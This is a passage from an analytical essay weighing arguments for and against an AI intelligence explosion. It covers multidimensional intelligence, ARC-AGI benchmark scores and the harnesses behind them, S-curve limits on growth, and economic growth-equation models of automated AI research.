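Any set of weights will put minds in a total order. The trouble is that there are too many possible orders, and all sides have yet to agree on one, whether on grounds of simplicity or anything else.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop this into a general case against what they call the linear model. "Linear" refers to the ranking of minds from less to more intelligent, not the speed of progress. They point out that an exponential curve of intelligence presupposes such a ranking. Without one, intelligence can't grow exponentially, though something else may.

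They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens. They call intelligence "massively multidimensional" because the possible goals and environments are extremely numerous and nobody has a definitive way to sort and weight them. A researcher could build a model that gives some system an intelligence of 3.56, but someone else could always build an equally plausible model that gives a very different result.

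Chilson and Schwitzgebel also criticize the mark labelled "human". They argue that commentators tend to move it, as they did with chess, which people stopped seeing as a peak of intellect once computers mastered it. They also see no principled reason to use the human mix of abilities as the standard. People learn languages easily but have a small working memory and do arithmetic slowly. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, and nobody uses them as the benchmark.

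They call thinking that resembles the typical human kind "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to be "strange intelligence" instead, with superhuman insight and surprising errors sometimes occurring in the same domain. For example, researchers can make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, get a picture badly wrong by altering it in ways that people cannot see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to features of the data that people don't perceive, which counts against critics who take such errors as proof that the program understands nothing. Optical illusions fool people too, and people don't usually conclude from this that humans lack general intelligence.

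Neither one absurd mistake nor a high IQ score therefore shows how capable a system is overall. IQ tests may correlate with wider abilities in people, but there is no guarantee that they do in language models, which already score above the human average on some of these tests.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on an argument by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who divides "hyperintelligent" AI into two types. A superintelligence exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest, while a "savant system" exceeds them in some domains and falls far short in others. She classes current chatbots as savant systems. She warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard, because a savant system never has to pass through a humanlike stage.

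That warning is hard to square with Kelly's use of the same idea. He concluded from the variety of minds that a superhuman takeover is very unlikely. Schneider's version implies that a machine could be powerful, and perhaps dangerous, while still failing at things a child can do.

An arbitrary scale can still be useful. Economic output is also a weighted sum of unlike things, such as haircuts and steel, and different weights give different growth rates. Economists use it anyway because prices are reasonable weights for many purposes. Someone could similarly weight an AI system's skills by the wages people earn for them. The total would be a poor measure of general intelligence, but it would measure economic usefulness, which might be what an employer or a government needs to know.

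### What an intelligence explosion needs

Good's argument relies on one activity, designing machines. In the table, neither System X nor the person is better at all three skills, but X is better at both coding and experiments. If AI research needed only those two skills, X would be the better researcher, and its poor judgement of people would not slow the loop. An intelligence explosion therefore requires superiority only in the skills of AI research.

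Much of the popular inference survives this objection. Steps 1 and 2 concern a measured quantity and its trend, so they don't depend on what the quantity measures. Step 3 fails as worded, and step 4 can no longer assume a single crossing. Step 5 survives because Good's argument doesn't need a general scale. Step 6 survives for AI research, but it extends to medicine, diplomacy or war only if those skills rise too, as Chalmers's argument requires.

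This defence is incomplete, however, because AI research isn't a single skill. Researchers have to choose questions, write code, run experiments and recognise which results matter. If coding takes up half their time, a machine that coded instantly but could do nothing else would only double the pace of research. The uneven abilities that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect could therefore slow the loop if AI were weak at something research requires. Kelly made the related claim that inventing new kinds of minds takes experiments, data, and trial and error as well as intelligence. Whether such a weakness exists depends on current systems and laboratories, and can't be inferred from the absence of a total order.

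### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet, who argued against an intelligence explosion in 2017, proposed a different kind of measure in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, he thought AI research wavered between treating intelligence as success at particular tasks and treating it as the ability to adapt to new ones. A chess program, for example, plays chess well but has almost no ability to adapt to other tasks.

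Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it has had. If two systems play a game equally well, but one learned in ten rounds and the other in ten million, the first is more intelligent on this definition. Developers therefore cannot raise a system's intelligence just by giving it more practice at the task. To measure intelligence this way, someone still has to choose which tasks to include and how much each one counts.

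Chollet built a test on this idea, now called ARC-AGI. In its first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97 and 98 per cent, and between them solved every task. Members of the public attempted the ARC-AGI-2 tasks without special training, and at least two people solved each one.

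*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) replaced the grid puzzles with turn-based games. The player has to explore and work out both the goal and how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them. People can solve all the games.

The score reflects efficiency as well as success. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize compares the number of actions an AI system uses on each level with a human baseline. A system gets no bonus for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more. A low percentage can therefore reflect extra actions on solved levels as well as unsolved levels.

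Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly in 2026. The best score at the March launch was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the benchmark's paper. The original version had put a different model first, with 0.37 per cent. In July, ARC Prize's report on Claude Opus 5 gave that model 30.16 per cent. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave that model two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

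The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages the model's memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter, even with its reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 points higher than its score with the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort.

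Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As TNW points out, Sol got that score on the Standard harness, so the two scores come from different tests. Sol's results also depended on the software around it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

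ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of harnesses. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which scored under 1 per cent overall, reached 97.1 per cent on one known environment with a hand-crafted harness. Much of the intelligence behind that result may have come from the people who wrote the software. The Provider Adapter is different because remembering one's earlier reasoning is useful in any game, and human players do it all the time. The 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing models over the year, while 99.9 per cent is more informative about what Astra can do when its memory works well.

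ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho at 100 per cent on the public demonstration set in July. Developers can study those games in advance, so a perfect score on them proves less than one on hidden games would.

Astra also took fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels, and ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize does not consider mastering the test proof of artificial general intelligence, because its games are closed and deterministic, while the real world is open-ended.

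Chollet's definition gives another reason for caution. The score counts the actions a system takes in a game but not the experience it gained in training, which for a large model far exceeds what a person could read or play in a lifetime. Astra learns new games in very few moves, but whether it is efficient in Chollet's full sense depends on how much of its training should count as practice.

The results still count against Kelly's second heresy. He expected specialised systems to outperform any general-purpose mind, yet the model that finished FrontierMath's hardest tier also learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than most of the people tested. The results affect his first heresy less. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so its tests cover abilities in which machines started far behind. When a machine catches up in one of them, that leaves one fewer thing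 that people do better, and the rest still need to be checked one by one.

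## The case that growth meets limits

Even if intelligence had a single scale, progress along it might slow down. Epidemics, trees and the sales of new products all grow quickly for a while and then level off. Many sceptics expect machine intelligence to do the same, and some think it will level off long before anything that could be called an explosion.

### Modis and the S-curve

Modis (2012) makes the most general version of this argument in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He maintains that natural growth that looks exponential always turns out to follow an S-curve. He starts from the logistic law, which biologists use for rabbits in a fenced field. Under this law, the rate of growth is proportional to both the growth already achieved and the growth still to come. The growth achieved by time t is X = M ÷ (1 + e<sup>−α(t − t₀)</sup>), where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time of the midpoint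 and α sets the steepness.

The logistic curve in the table starts at 1, has a ceiling of 1,000 and almost doubles each year at first. The exponential curve beside it, chosen to fit years 0 to 7, starts at 1.03 and grows by 96.6 per cent a year.

| Year | Logistic | Share of ceiling | Fitted exponential | Exponential's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.1% | 1.03 | +3% |
| 2 | 3.99 | 0.4% | 3.97 | 0% |
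| 4 | 15.8 | 1.6% | 15.4 | −3% |
| 7 | 114 | 11% | 117 | +3% |
| 8 | 204 | 20% | 230 | +13% |
| 10 | 506 | 51% | 887 | +75% |
| 12 | 804 | 80% | 3,430 | +327% |

The exponential and logistic curves stay within 3 per cent of each other until the logistic has passed a tenth of its ceiling. Few measures of AI are that precise, so an analyst with seven years of data could not tell which curve was right. Five years later, the exponential is more than four times as high as the logistic.

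Modis uses a stricter comparison, between the logistic curve and the exponential it approaches far back in time. That exponential is 11 per cent higher than the logistic when the logistic reaches a tenth of its ceiling. But someone fitting real data doesn't know the ceiling and will naturally choose the exponential that fits best.

Modis found that an exponential curve fitted cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic curve did. The two curves then diverged, when the total was at about 20 per cent of the logistic curve's ceiling.

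Modis also thinks Kurzweil was careless in fitting curves to data. Kurzweil treated US gross domestic product as exponential because the correlation between his curve and the data was close to 1. Modis points out that any two rising straight lines correlate perfectly, even if one is nearly flat and the other nearly vertical. He instead used chi-square, which adds up the mismatches between a curve and the data. He got 1,112 for a logistic and 3,250 for an exponential. Some of that advantage is automatic, because an exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic can never fit worse than the best exponential. Still, a threefold difference suggests that growth had slowed.

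In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil objected that his law covers only information technology, so GDP is irrelevant. He added that growth in the number of calculations per second a dollar buys had not slowed, whatever happened to individual technologies such as the shrinking transistor.

Modis expects the whole succession of technologies to follow a larger S-curve. In his model, each technology lasts longest around the midpoint of the larger curve, and lifetimes shorten again as that curve nears its ceiling. When product lifetimes fall to about a third of what they once were, he infers that the underlying technology is about 87 per cent exhausted. By this rule, the faster turnover that Kurzweil takes for acceleration would be a sign that technology is nearing its limits. But Modis supports the pattern with only a few historical cases, including the discovery of the chemical elements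 and the building of Italy's railways.

### When the curve bends

This ambiguity undermines both the enthusiast's forecast and the sceptic's. A logistic with a ceiling of one million would match the exponential column almost exactly through year 7, so data with errors of 3 per cent cannot distinguish that ceiling from one of 1,000. If the human level were 500, the lower ceiling would be twice the human level and the higher one 2,000 times. Analysts who fit these curves to time horizons face the same problem.

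Modis's fit to world population since 1900 flattens out. His fit to the past 2,000 years has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, over 200 times today's population, and he puts the uncertainty on that figure at up to 75 per cent either way.

He tries to estimate the ceiling with a rule of thumb. He argues that a growth process cannot seriously affect society until it has achieved about a tenth of its potential. Computing already has a serious effect, so he concludes that at most about a fourteenfold increase remains. The same rule applied in 1980, when banks and airlines already relied on computers, would have ruled out nearly all the growth that followed.

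Modis's forecasts have fared badly for the same reason. In 2012 he predicted that the number of transistors on a processor would grow by a factor of eight at most. Intel's largest processors then had about 3 billion, which puts the limit near 25 billion. Thorstad gives 114 billion for the best circuits of 2022, although that figure isn't restricted to Intel. Modis also expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stall at 33 per cent for about a decade, but well over half the people there are now online.

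Kurzweil himself accepts that physics limits computation, but he calculates that computing per dollar could still grow trillions of times over before reaching the limit. His estimate doesn't show how much intelligence the extra computing would produce.

### Thorstad's reasons for a slowdown

Since curve-fitting can't show when growth will slow, a sceptic has to explain what would slow it. Thorstad offers several causes. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires extraordinary growth, so its advocates need extraordinary evidence, which they have not yet produced. He doesn't claim that these causes make an intelligence explosion physically impossible.

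His main argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty US-approved medicines. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

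Computer chips are the case closest to AI. Thorstad cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, or by half about every ten years. Moore's law held only because companies kept adding researchers and money.

Thorstad partly accepts that machines may be better researchers than people, because human scientists spend ever longer learning what their predecessors found, and machines can hold far more knowledge. But he thinks machines, like people, will make the easy discoveries first.

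The chip figures also support his opponents' case. Doubling every two years multiplied the number of transistors by about three million over those 43 years, while research effort grew eighteenfold. Growth stayed exponential even though ideas got harder to find, because effort grew too. Whether rising difficulty would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on how fast machines could add to the research effort, which the pond analogy doesn't address.

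Thorstad makes better use of the same figures against Bostrom, who models the rate of AI improvement as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom gets a hyperbola only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. To argue that it does, he assumes that capacity has doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. But the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, and after correcting for this, the history of hardware suggests that recalcitrance rises.

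Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. Faster AI research would still have to wait for its slowest steps, which might include mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. But a slow step only caps the speed-up. If a step that takes a tenth of the original time can't be sped up at all, the whole process can still become up to ten times faster.

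Chipmaking also faces physical and economic limits. Packing more transistors into the same area raises the energy that a circuit must carry, and too much energy will overheat it. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, a size at which quantum effects begin to interfere. New chip plants cost billions of dollars. These limits are good reasons to expect one way of making chips to stop improving, but weaker reasons to expect AI to stop near the human level, because the brain runs on far less power than a data centre.

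Finally, Thorstad argues that extra hardware adds little intelligence. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose linearly at best. If intelligence did grow in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

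The straight lines depend partly on the choice of scale. In chess and Go, every 400 Elo points multiply a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and the time horizon is now a candidate. A narrower version of his point about hardware still holds, namely that a doubling of computing power is not evidence that anything else has doubled.

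### Chollet on science and its setting

Chollet argued for limits years before he designed the ARC tests. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he claimed that science progresses in a straight line even though the effort put into it grows exponentially. By his figures, the number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, yet he thought physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before.

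He built a small simulation to explain this. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and each makes the set of remaining discoveries with the greatest total impact that their effort allows. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher makes an impact of 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

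Chollet calls this decline exponential, but the second researcher achieves only 39 per cent as much as the first, so an exponential decline would make the third figure about 120. The simulation does illustrate that easy, important discoveries are made early when the supply is finite. Chollet then applies the idea to an AI that rewrites its own code. Each discovery makes the next one quicker but is also worth less, so the AI's progress eventually dwindles to nothing. He concedes that progress could be exponential at the start if enough big discoveries are available. Like Modis's curve, his model doesn't determine how long that early phase would last.

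Chollet returned to the subject in November 2017 with the essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which still gives the essay's title as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion".

The essay's central claim is that intelligence depends on its setting. A mind needs a body, an upbringing and a culture, so Chollet thought improving the brain alone would achieve little. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no books and few problems that made full use of their ability.

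Yudkowsky agreed that every mind needs some experience, but argued that it doesn't necessarily need a lot. People can work on the Moon, although evolution didn't prepare them for it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days. Go favours his argument, because a computer can play the game without waiting for anything to happen in the outside world, whereas the largest AI experiments take time and a lot of hardware.

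Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over their circumstances. Yudkowsky thought people were too similar for this to prove much, since their brains are all about the same size and design. The achievements of the cleverest chimpanzee, he argued, would have been a poor guide to what humans could do. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of the essay, accepted that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence. But he thought that a simulated population of average people, if large and fast enough, would speed up scientific discovery.

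The three also disagreed about the pace of science. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent progress has been linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to slow a single machine. Barak thought science was accelerating because its results feed back into it. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. Chollet had already allowed for that feedback but claimed that rising difficulty cancels it out. None of them had a unit for measuring scientific progress, so "linear" was mostly an impression.

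Chollet claimed that self-improving systems are common and never explode. His examples included robots that help make better robots, empires that use conquered resources for further conquests, and investors who reinvest their gains. He held that bottlenecks and counter-reactions keep such systems to linear or S-shaped growth, and that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially. Yudkowsky replied that world GDP has grown exponentially, which required people to work around the economy's bottlenecks. Chollet's investment example also counts against him, because money reinvested at a steady return grows exponentially.

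In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet made the point more carefully. He accepted that recursive self-improvement is real, but said that improving one part of a system typically makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't refute this version and even gives it some support. He guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, without new physical experiments, progress might be only 50 times faster. He also guessed that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up today's researchers by a factor of five at most.

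On those guesses, bottlenecks remove 95 per cent of the researchers' extra speed, and the rest still produces fifty years of progress in one. So the disagreement is about how much speed is lost. Chollet's evidence that science needs ever more effort is a good reason to expect a large loss, but he gives no argument that it must be large enough to keep progress linear.

### Cegłowski's talk

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a popular sceptical talk, *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), at a web conference in Zagreb in the same year as Harris's TED talk. He set out the premises for an intelligence explosion and then made fun of them. He nonetheless saw no reason to think that people are near the natural limit of intelligence, and said that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart.

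Several of Cegłowski's arguments are comic versions of Chollet's. He argued that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to start making microchips again, because their skill depends on a whole civilisation. This argument works against an isolated genius, but an AI in a data centre is already connected to the civilisation that built it. He also saw no reason to assume that an intelligent machine would want to improve itself, because the smartest person he had ever met was a roommate who spent his time playing *World of Warcraft*. This is a fair objection to treating ambition as part of intelligence, but it is weaker when a company instructs its machines to do AI research.

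He also argued from the AI of the day, which succeeded by training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data. Idle Words describes the result as opaque, with no way to make repeated small improvements except by retraining on more data. Retraining can be part of a self-improvement loop, but each round is then slow and expensive, and the loop depends on a supply of data and computing power.

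### What the present curve runs on

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claims that this dependence explains the progress of recent years. He argues that capability has grown because developers have used ever larger inputs, which people control, and not because the machines generated it themselves. He puts annual spending on AI research and development at $52 billion in 2020 and a projected $250 billion in 2025, which is growth of about 37 per cent a year. Ten more years at that rate would bring annual spending to about $5.8 trillion, more than Germany's current annual economic output.

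Over roughly the same period, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. El Louadi reads this as diminishing returns. But MMLU, like FrontierMath, has a maximum score, so gains have to shrink near the top however much the models improve. El Louadi also took his spending figures from several firms' estimates, which may not all count the same expenses.

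His other evidence is a chart of error falling between 2012 and 2025, without the sudden acceleration that self-improvement might cause. However, he plotted expected errors, not measured ones. He estimated them by applying a standard formula to Epoch AI's data on the growth of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. That formula turns exponential growth into a straight line on his chart, so a jump due to self-improvement could not have appeared there even if one had happened.

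In a related complaint reported by The Decoder, Chollet argued that bigger models no longer advance true intelligence, citing how far systems such as GPT-4.5 lagged behind people on the ARC tests. Scores on those tests have since risen steeply, which weakens his evidence about AI's current abilities but doesn't show that bigger models caused the rise.

The formula El Louadi used, a scaling law, is sound enough in itself. Researchers who train models of different sizes have found that a model's error falls as a power of the training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same percentage. Thorstad notes that this return is lower than Chalmers's proportionality thesis requires. Under the leading scaling laws, a shortage of one input can also limit the gains from the others, as when a developer adds computing power but runs short of data.

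Under a scaling law, steady progress requires multiplying the inputs. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by 10 per cent, and that compute grows tenfold every two years, from 1 unit to 10 and then to 100. The error falls by 10 per cent every two years. Now suppose that, once compute reaches 100 units, limits on budgets, chip factories or power stations hold its growth to 100 units a year. The next tenfold increase, to 1,000 units, takes nine years, and the one after that takes ninety. On a chart, progress seems to have almost stopped, even though developers are still adding as much compute every year as they had in total when the slowdown began.

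This kind of slowdown could happen even if intelligence has no ceiling. It could also come before AI reaches human level, because construction and finance determine how fast the inputs grow, and neither depends on how AI compares with humans. Someone extrapolating past scores would miss the slowdown unless they also asked whether the inputs could keep growing.

Better algorithms could make up some of the difference. Halving the computing needed to get a result has the same effect as doubling the hardware. In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil quoted an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. Solving one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms accounted for a factor of roughly 43,000, or about one doubling a year.

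If AI algorithms improved at the same rate while hardware stood still, each tenfold gain in the example would take about 3.3 years instead of two. Progress would slow by 40 per cent but remain exponential. However, planning problems may allow unusually large gains from better algorithms, and AI researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need the hardware that would be scarce.

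Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, AI systems that took over the research could overcome diminishing returns, and progress could accelerate even if computing power stayed fixed.

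## The case that feedback decides: when self-improvement would run away

Diminishing returns slow a field down only when research effort doesn't grow fast enough to offset them. While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as laboratories can hire and pay them. Once AI does the research, every improvement in AI also adds to the effort behind the next one. Some economists and AI researchers therefore think that whether self-improvement runs away depends almost entirely on the strength of this feedback, and that the past shape of the curve is weak evidence.

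### One equation and three outcomes

Most of their models reduce to one equation:

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

Here A measures how capable the AI is, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent r sets the strength of the feedback.

At r = 1, doubling A doubles the amount it gains each month, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. Below 1, doubling A less than doubles the monthly gain, so the percentage rate falls. Above 1, the percentage rate keeps rising and A goes to infinity at a definite date, which is a mathematical singularity.

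Each doubling takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the one before. At r = 2 this factor is one half, as on the hyperbola in the earlier table. At r = 1.1 it is 0.933, so if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about eleven months and the third about ten and a half. The whole infinite series of doublings takes about 15 years. At r = 0.9 each doubling takes 7 per cent longer than the last, and the total time grows without limit.

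*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls these outcomes "fizzling out" (r below 1), "knife-edge" (r exactly 1) and "self-sustaining acceleration" (r above 1). "Fizzling out" is a little misleading, because only the percentage growth rate declines. At r = 0.9, A still grows roughly as the tenth power of time and eventually passes every finite level.

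### Where the exponent comes from

Many of these models take r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating each other's work or getting in each other's way. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ = 0.6.

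The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, the same effort always adds the same percentage to A. At β = 0.5, doubling A reduces that percentage to 71 per cent of its earlier value. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

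With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so growth slows. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to exponential growth in the population, and with it the number of researchers.

Now suppose that AI can do all the research. Let A be the AI's efficiency, meaning how much research it does per unit of computing power, and hold the total computing power, C, fixed. The AI workforce is then L = CA. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation:

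dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

This is the growth equation again, with exponent r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ > β, or equivalently when λ/β > 1. This fraction is the returns ratio, the number of times AI's research input doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. When A doubles, the AI workforce doubles too and research goes 1.52 times as fast, but each further percentage gain becomes 1.41 times as hard to get. Speed increases more than difficulty, so the growth rate rises by about 7 per cent. The returns ratio is 1.2 and r is 1.1. If β is 0.7 instead, each further percentage gain becomes 1.62 times as hard to get. Difficulty then increases more than speed, so the growth rate falls by about 7 per cent. The returns ratio is 0.86 and r is 0.9.

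The letter r has different meanings in this literature. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the returns ratio, so the example with β = 0.5 has an r of 1.2 in that paper's notation and 1.1 in Ord's. Both numbers cross 1 at the same point, but the ratio determines whether growth accelerates, while the difference λ − β determines how sharply. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the ratio is still 1.2, but Ord's r is only 1.05, and growth takes about 29 first-doubling times to reach infinity instead of 15.

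### One curve, two futures

These equations show why the past curve is poor evidence about whether self-improvement would run away. Imagine two laboratories that have each doubled the efficiency of their AI every year for a decade. In both, λ is 0.6. The northern laboratory has a β of 0.5 and had to double its research effort every 14 months to sustain that rate. The southern one has a β of 0.7, so it had to double its effort every 10 months.

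Efficiency at the two laboratories follows the same straight line on a logarithmic chart. Then AI takes over the research at both, and neither receives any more people or computing power. Efficiency now doubles faster and faster at the northern laboratory and more and more slowly at the southern one, a difference nobody could have predicted from the chart.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill explain that if doubling the number of researchers quadruples the efficiency of the software, the returns are 2. Cunningham and colleagues show that when efficiency and effort both grow steadily, this returns ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Forethought estimates that AI software has improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies a ratio above 1.

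The same arithmetic changes what Thorstad's figures for computer chips imply. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, a ratio of around 5. That ratio would have been high enough for a runaway loop if transistors could have done the research.

### Large change without infinity

Whether r is above or below 1 does not by itself determine whether the future is dramatic or dull. The table shows how long A takes to make gains of different sizes, in multiples of the time its first doubling takes.

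| Gain in A | r = 1.1 | r = 1 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (1 doubling) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 times (5 doublings) | 4.4 | 5 | 5.8 |
| About a thousand times (10 doublings) | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| About a million times (20 doublings) | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| About a billion times (30 doublings) | 13.1 | 30 | 97.5 |
| Infinity | 14.9 | never | never |

A thousandfold gain takes less than twice as long at r = 0.9 as at r = 1.1, even though growth is slowing in the first case and heading for infinity in the second. The gap becomes large only after many more doublings, and real limits may have stopped both processes by then.

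The table also leaves out k, and k can matter more than r. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If the workforce grows a thousandfold when AI takes over the research, and λ = 0.6, research goes 63 times as fast. If efficiency had been doubling every year, the next doubling would take about six days, and even at r = 0.9 the million-fold gain would take about eight months.

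That calculation leaves out the time the new workers would spend waiting for experiments and training runs, so it is close to a best case. But it counts against the strong claim that feedback determines nearly everything. The size of the initial jump also matters, and a developer could get an enormous speed-up from that jump even with r below 1.

Two researchers could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely, if they define the term differently. Chan and colleagues define it as progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, which is possible at r = 0.9. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is impossible at r = 0.9.

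### When research needs more than labour

The derivation of r treats labour as the only input to research. AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments, so the result depends on how easily more labour could make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power well. When σ is below 1, research stalls without enough of both.

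*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, works out the condition for each case, with the computing power for experiments held fixed. When σ is above 1, the original condition still applies. When σ is exactly 1, only part of λ counts, because some of the research input comes from computing power that isn't growing. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r falls below 1 once experiments account for more than a sixth of research input. If they account for half, r is 0.6.

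When σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, so ideas must get easier to find as technology advances. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. So if thinking and experiments are poor enough substitutes, the feedback from AI labour doesn't affect whether growth eventually runs away.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which a loop could accelerate for a while and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses one unit of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process need a thousand times less computing power, the total falls from 2 units to 1.001. Overall efficiency has only roughly doubled, and further improvement to the same process can save at most another 0.001 units. Someone who measured the loop early in the spurt might find strong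 feedback and expect it to last.

Efficiency also differs from intelligence. The substitution L = CA implies that a thousand copies of a weak researcher are as good as one researcher who is a thousand times more productive. Tadepalli objects that enough first-year computer science students would then be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, AI has to become more efficient and also able to do a growing share of research tasks. With greater efficiency alone, research is eventually held up by the tasks that only people can do, while automating more tasks without greater efficiency spreads the same computing power more thinly.

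Ord accepts that the standard model describes an explosion of labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. He regards the standard model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. That is reasonable if AI can already do every research task when the loop begins. Otherwise, Tadepalli's model gives a reason to think the standard model is too optimistic about growth.

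### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Researchers modelled such loops long before they borrowed Jones's equation. In the simple form of Ray Solomonoff's speed explosion that Ord retells, successive doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so r is 2. Jones's equation gives that value only if researchers never duplicate effort and ideas never get harder to find.

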